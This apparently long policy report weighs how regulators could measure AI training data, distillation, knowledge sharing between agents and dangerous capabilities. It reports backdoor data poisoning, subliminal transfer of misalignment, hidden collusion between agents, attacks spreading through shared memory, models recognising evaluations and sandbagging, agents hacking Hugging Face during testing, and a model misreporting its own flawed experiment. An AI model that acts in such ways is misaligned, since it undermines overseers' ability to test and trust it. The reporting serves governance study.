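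A long verbatim copy is much stronger evidence that a model was trained on a particular work. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% from GPT-4.1. No model could produce so much of a novel by chance. But famous books appear all over the internet, so the result doesn't show where the developer got its copy. A model's failure to reproduce a book also doesn't show that the book was absent from its training data.

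### Proving what a model trained on

A developer that cooperates can offer better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on the training transcript that Shavit proposed for checking compute. The developer gives the transcript to a verifier and must also commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents the developer from searching for a convenient seed later.

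The verifier then uses the fact that models predict data unusually well just after training on it. If the developer claims that a batch of data was used between the fifth and sixth saved versions, the sixth should show this advantage on that batch, and the advantage should fade in later versions. The verifier checks a random sample from each stage. If the developer has substituted more acceptable data for the data it really used, the temporary improvement will be missing. The verifier can also re-run suspicious stages.

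The method caught a wide variety of forgeries, but the main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. It is better at detecting declared data that the developer never used than small amounts of data that the developer used but did not declare. It also proves only which files the model was trained on, so it would not reveal that an unlabeled book among them was pirated.

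### What the data did to the model

A regulator concerned with safety may care more about what a model learned from its data than about where the data came from. Researchers can sometimes test this directly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, performed about as well on other tasks, and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Running such a comparison on one of the largest models would mean paying for the training run twice.

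Small amounts of data can also have large effects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a secret phrase, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A summary based on the EU's 3% rule would not mention them, and a check for undeclared data could easily miss them. Even an inspector who read every document might not recognise the danger. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

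## Detecting what models learn from one another

Models can also acquire knowledge from other models with little or no training. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which adds little training compute. AI agents can also pass each other solutions while they run, which adds none because the models themselves don't change. A regulator would therefore need evidence other than training compute to detect these transfers, and the companies that run the models hold most of it.

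### How a small run inherits costly abilities

To distil a model, a developer sends prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, to the teacher model, discards the bad answers and trains the student model to predict the rest token by token. A developer that runs the teacher on its own computers can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which holds more information than the text, but customers of a commercial model usually get only the text.

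Much of the saving from training on another model's answers comes from avoiding failed attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 tries, a developer using reinforcement learning must generate about 100 answers to get one success to learn from. A teacher model that has already had this training succeeds far more often, and the student model can learn directly from its answers. The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the steps as well as the result.

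In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, it solved 72.6%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 1/6,500 of the EU's threshold, not counting the compute used to train R1.

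Far smaller training sets are also common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and that developers who use it still need advanced chips.

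### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to The News International, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

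Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. None of the companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave volumes for five. These volumes cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

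| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Even the largest of these campaigns would add little to a student's training compute. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and a developer trained a model with 37 billion active parameters on all of them once, this would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or around 2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, which has the same number of active parameters.

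The figures come from a company that competes with the accused developers and supports export controls against China. They count exchanges, not how many ended up in training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

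China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a normal technical and commercial issue. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

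The US government has mostly issued warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reported.

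None of this restricts distillation itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that export controls did not cover it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, wrote that by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. The strongest measure since then, a rule that took effect on November 19, requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, but it does not restrict copying a model's answers.

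### What the provider can see in its traffic

The teacher model's provider can record who sent each request, when, from which internet address and with which payment card, along with the prompt and the answer. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some of DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

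Counting requests per account would miss some of these campaigns. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is high but possible for a busy programmer with coding agents. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, so a provider could find the campaign only by linking the accounts.

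The link to a particular company is harder to establish, and outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic says it used internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies that saw the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A regulator could ask to see this evidence, but it would include customers' data. A duty to detect distillation would also require companies to monitor what their customers ask.

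Some transfers produce no suspicious traffic. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged the conversations of ordinary users. The provider then sees only ordinary use, and the evidence of distillation is a sales contract between the vendor and the buyer. If the teacher's weights are public, the student's developer can run the teacher on its own chips, and no provider receives the queries.

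Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The company now gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the full reasoning, and uses classifiers to block attempts. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but distillation is still useful. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

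Some outside evidence suggests that the safeguards work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said the safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. But Anthropic can only measure the distillation it recognises, so the 90% to 99% figure excludes any campaign it missed.

The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to 100,000 a day for a provider that receives 100 million harmless requests daily. This false-positive rate doesn't measure the share of distillation attempts that get through. A regulator could measure that by hiring a team to run distillation campaigns without warning the provider's security staff, and counting how many tokens the team collected before the provider stopped it.

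### What tests on the finished model can show

If the traffic records are missing, an investigator can look for traces of the teacher in the student. The crudest method is to ask the student what it is. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Such answers are weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers and any developer that crawls it will collect some.

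Writing style can reveal which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy doesn't carry over to identifying which model another model learned from. A model trained on another's output also picks up habits from its other data, and two unrelated models may write alike because their developers hired the same labelling firm.

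In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teachers of small student models from a list of candidates. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students tended to use the same grammatical patterns as their teachers. The method works only if the real teacher is on the list, and a student with several teachers would be harder to trace.

Error rates are better for the related problem of detecting whether one model was derived from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested for this by comparing the two models' answers with those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those they flagged were derived, and they found 80% to 90% of all derived models. But the derived models had mostly started from the other model's weights, which leaves much stronger similarities than learning from its text, and no model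 tested had more than 4 billion parameters.

A provider can get stronger evidence by watermarking its model's output in advance. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the provider's software slightly favours one half. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. An investigator with the key can generate 10,000 tokens from the student and count those in the favoured half. An unrelated model should produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in a billion tests.

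*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a student model trained on a teacher's watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues detected this trace when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of a false alarm. However, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that the student's developer can remove the inherited watermark by paraphrasing the teacher's text before training or by correcting the student's word choices afterwards. A positive result also shows only that the watermarked text reached the student's training data. The developer might have bought it or found it on the web.

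### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a teacher model's outputs may not reveal what a student model learns from being trained on them, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer containing anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples for ten passes. Asked for its favourite animal, this student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students of a teacher without this preference showed no such change.

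Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it generate numbers, and also removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

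The mathematics explains why the content need not matter. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters and a small amount of training moves the teacher's by Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

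step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, because the overlap is never negative. The proof covers only a single small step, but the experiments suggest that the effect persists through much longer training.

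Subliminal learning also depends on a shared starting point. Traits generally did not pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial parameters. When one company distills a rival's model, the two models usually don't share a starting point, so subliminal learning matters more when a company trains on the output of its own earlier models or when several developers build on the same open-weight model.

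Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not reliably spot the trait in the examples. They also found that putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not transfer the trait. A regulator would therefore learn more from knowing which model generated the data and which model the student started from than from inspecting the data. Developers can easily record this information. If the two models share an ancestor, the developer should test the student for the teacher's known faults, however clean the data looks.

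### How agents share knowledge while they run

Agents can help one another without any of these training steps. They use four main channels, and the available evidence differs a great deal from channel to channel.

| Channel | Record | Who holds it | Can a person read it? | What one could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text logs, if somebody keeps them | The company or platform running the agents | Yes, unless the agents use a code | Messages, tokens, pairs of agents |
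| Shared memory and instruction files | The files and their past versions | The owner of the store | Yes | Entries, reads, writes, agents with access |
| Weights or adapters | Files with digital fingerprints | The developer or a hosting site | No | Files, size, downloads |
| Internal states | Usually none, because the chips overwrite them | Nobody, unless the operator saves them | No | Transfers, bytes |

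Messages, such as those agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident, are the easiest to inspect because ordinary software can store them at little cost. But an agent could hide information in its choice of words. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) tested this ability and found it limited in most models of the time, but noticeably better in GPT-4.

Shared memory lasts longer than a conversation. An agent might save a working program, a note on which approach failed, or a file of instructions that every later agent reads before starting. In Voyager, a 2023 system for the video game Minecraft, an agent wrote a short program for each skill it mastered, stored it in a library and retrieved it when a similar task came up. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, without any change to its underlying model, GPT-4. Another agent also improved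 when the researchers gave it the library.

Mistakes and attacks can spread through memory too. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and kept pictures in memory. A single manipulated picture placed in one agent's memory spread harmful behaviour to almost all the agents. An operator can inspect every entry in this kind of memory, but a harmful entry may look like any other.

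Developers can also pass on trained changes as an adapter, a small file that modifies a large model. In the common LoRA method, the developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 131,000 numbers, instead of 16.8 million. A hosting site can count downloads and check whether two files are identical, but finding out what an adapter does requires loading it into the model and testing it. Making an adapter requires training, so it adds at least a little to a compute total.

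Agents can exchange internal states instead of language. When a transformer reads text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the key-value cache. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form another model could use. The pair was roughly 3% to 5% more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and about twice as fast. Ramesh and Li (2025) instead paused one model halfway through its layers and mixed in the other's intermediate results. This method performed up to 27% better than exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation.

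In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), agents also think without writing words, by feeding their internal states back in as the next input, and then pass their caches to the next agent. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, while the agents wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens. An inspector who measured communication by counting tokens would conclude that these agents had shared much less.

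Saving a model's internal states for inspection would take a lot of storage. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token adds about 258,000 numbers to the cache, or roughly half a megabyte in 16-bit format. The cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 5 gigabytes, while the text takes up about 40 kilobytes. The operator could save a sample, but researchers can so far work out only part of what these numbers mean.

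At present, exchanging internal states between models mostly requires one operator with full access to both, because commercial services don't give customers the cache. A regulator could therefore ask companies whether their agents do this and confirm the answer from the code, which is much easier than finding out what the agents told each other.

### Identifiers, logs and indexes

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents did. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running instance its own identifier, because two copies of a model can have different instructions, tools and users. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up its developer, certifications and past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to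 tie an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.

Identifiers would help investigators reconstruct who took part in an exchange, but they don't record what was shared. They are also only as reliable as the identity check behind them, as the thousands of false accounts in the distillation campaigns show. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a similar problem. The security company Wiz found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that the site had no way to tell whether a post came from an agent or a person. A regulator counting agents would have got a number nearly 90 times larger than one counting owners.

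Logs come closer to recording knowledge transfer, but each platform's logs cover only its own part. If an agent on one company's service writes a file to another company's cloud storage and a third company's agent reads it, an investigator needs three sets of logs and a common identifier to connect them. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can switch logging off. Chan and colleagues recognise that collecting this information could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold it. Recording who read and wrote which file, but deleting the contents soon afterwards unless there is an incident, would reduce the threat to privacy.

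Companies disclose little about their AI agents. The first *AI Agent Index* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agent systems and found that only 13 had a published safety policy. The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents in more detail. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven had published the stable technical details a website needs to recognise them. Because the index relies mainly on public information, it measures how well companies document their agents, not what the agents exchange.

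No AI law appears to impose obligations triggered by distillation or sharing between agents. Distillation is not in itself illegal, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely on terms of service that restrict using their models to train competing ones. The AI Act comes closest on agents, since the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. The Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep those logs for at least six months, but none of these provisions is about knowledge passing between agents.

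### A thousand agents with a common store

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Every day, each agent tries one problem picked at random from a set of 1,000. An agent without a saved solution succeeds 5% of the time. Whenever an agent succeeds, it saves its solution in a common store, and any agent that later gets the same problem can reuse it with a 90% chance of success.

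Each problem gets about one attempt a day, so the share of problems with a stored solution after d days is roughly

1 − e^(−0.05d)

After 30 days, the store contains 78% of the problems. An agent succeeds on 90% of those and 5% of the rest, so it solves a random problem about 71% of the time (0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 5%). If the agents had not shared solutions, each would have stored one or two by then, and its success rate would still be about 5%.

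| Measure | First day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Parameters and their digital fingerprint | Original | Unchanged |
| Success rate of the model tested alone | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate with the store | 5% | 71% |
| Stored solutions | 0 | About 780 |
| Times an agent looked up a solution | 0 | About 14,500 |

Running the agents also takes little computation. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, all 30,000 attempts take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.006% of the EU's threshold.

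The improvement depends on the problems. If half were impossible for this model and it solved the others 10% of the time, its average success rate would still start at 5%, but it would reach 43% after 30 days and could never exceed 45%. The store also helps only when problems recur and agents can recognise a correct solution. The number of entries is therefore a poor trigger, because 780 recipes for formatting spreadsheets matter less than one for breaking into a hospital's network.

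A rule could instead require a company already covered to keep dated versions of any store its agents share, and to repeat its safety tests with the store attached when it grows or changes substantially. An inspector could then run the same model with the versions from day 1 and day 30 and measure the difference. This would work for a company that owns both the agents and the store. If 1,000 people ran the agents at home and copied solutions between them, no one would have a complete version to test.

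The store is also easy to move. At 5,000 tokens per solution, it contains about 3.9 million tokens, or 16 megabytes of text, small enough to email. Another company could attach it to a different model, or fine-tune a model of the same size on it using about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. After fine-tuning, the company could delete the store, and an inspector would have only the model to test.

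## Testing what a model can do

A capability test can reveal a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, whether from a huge training run, another model's answers or a store of solutions that agents share. It also measures something much closer to the harm than training compute does. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a duty that has to apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, cannot depend on a test score. Testing can also be risky, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack.

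### What a legal test has to specify

A law that applies to models "capable of serious cyberattacks" lets whoever runs the test decide which models qualify. To turn a capability into a legal measure, a drafter has to choose the tasks, specify the test conditions, set the score at which duties begin, and say what happens when a result is close to that score.

Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, a standard set of tools and a fixed budget for inference. The tasks are a sample of what an attacker might try, so luck affects the score. A model that would succeed at 45% of all such tasks has about an 18% chance of reaching 50, and one that would succeed at 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, the chance of each error drops below 3%.

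The law also has to specify whether the developer or the regulator gets the benefit of the doubt when a model scores close to the threshold. If a model that reaches the threshold only faces extra reporting requirements, the regulator could treat any model within five points of it as covered, and let the developer ask for a second test with new tasks. The regulator would need a clearer result to ban a model's release.

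The pass mark is harder to justify. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in capability or almost none. If so, a benchmark alone cannot show that a model becomes dangerous at 50%. A regulator would need separate evidence, such as an experiment in which novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help and fail without it.

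### What an index averages away

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from many models' scores on many benchmarks, which lets it compare models that were tested on different ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

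Under this formula, moving from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as moving from 50% to 67%. On a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, a few errors in the answer key can therefore hide a large difference in capability between those models. Flawed benchmarks are easy to find. Epoch AI graded four benchmarks in October 2026 and judged only one sound (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Four others didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

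An index score can also hide the ability a regulator cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. A legal trigger at an overall score of 165 would have covered Astra and missed Fable, despite Fable's higher software engineering score. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart put Fable's overall score at 166, presumably because Epoch AI had updated its estimates with new results. Fable would have crossed the trigger without any change to the model, so a law that used an index would have to name a fixed version of the index.

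Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. For each task, graders use a list of requirements they would set for an employee, and the score is the share of them that the model's output meets. At 100%, Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In the October round of 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

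The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. A handful of tasks from one employer cannot settle which model is better in general, but they show that two models with similar index scores can differ a lot at a particular job, so a rule about biological weapons needs a biology test.

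### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The score also depends on how many attempts count. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three close variants of each question, making 136 families of four, and every model answered every question six times.

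Consistency was measured as the chance that four answers picked at random from the model's six answers to a question are all correct. That chance is 1 if the model got all six right and 1/3 if it got five right. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer the same question correctly 16 times out of 16, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on all 16. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have scored about 70% on all 16 (0.978 to the power of 16), so it must fail repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the rest. The stricter test also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points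 behind on all 16.

These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also make mistakes on them, and a single person was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set.

The figure a law should use depends on the danger. Someone who wants a model to find a way into a bank's network can try 16 times and needs only one success. Nearly all of the 18 models scored 99% or more when one success in 16 tries counted as a pass. A hospital that lets a model adjust drug doses needs it to be right every time, and a single-try score doesn't measure either risk well.

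### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units that are easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

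chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, H is the time horizon, and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%, though it varies between tasks of that length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

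*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimates are too rough to support a law covering every model with a horizon above, say, eight hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a range that spans seven months of progress at the current rate.

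The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore much better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a particular model is above a legal threshold.

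Multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same amount of difficulty each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

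Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that test suites contain too few tasks that the latest models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that these models could do most of the tasks in its suite, and METR later labelled measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if two people attempted each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, the work would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over $1 million.

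The other reason is that software can't grade many important tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asks models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff consider none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A regulator that tested only tasks software can grade would overestimate how well models do open-ended work, and would learn little about dangers that depend on judgement.

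### Why one model gets different scores

A test shows only what the tester managed to get out of the model. METR first tries different supporting software on a separate set of practice tasks. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

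Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, can matter more than the choice of model. Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score from 35.3% to 67.6% by changing this setting. It can also change which model ranks higher. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At low effort, the older model came out ahead because its score fell by only 2.5 points, while the newer model's fell by at least 18. If a law didn't specify the effort setting for tests, each developer could choose the one that favored its model.

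Testers can also mistake their own errors for a model's limits. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. Human testers can make the same mistake, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

Refusals also lower test scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a customer who wants answers, but a regulator should test a version that doesn't refuse, because people can get around safeguards or steal the model's weights.

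Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores hardly changed. To limit leaks, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. But a company can record every question that testers send through its service, so a regulator would need fresh questions or a contract that forbids the company from training on the recorded ones.

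Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test can hold back during it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

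METR checked whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's written reasoning suggested this was unlikely, though the review caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so part of the assurance came from the company whose model was being tested.

Fine-tuning can provide more independent evidence. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. A regulator could use this method only if the law gave it the right to fine-tune the model.

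Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring an unredacted copy in confidence.

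### Capability in current law and proposals

The EU AI Act already considers models' capabilities but sets no threshold score for them. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's benchmark results, the number of tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its tools. The annex doesn't name a benchmark. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears.

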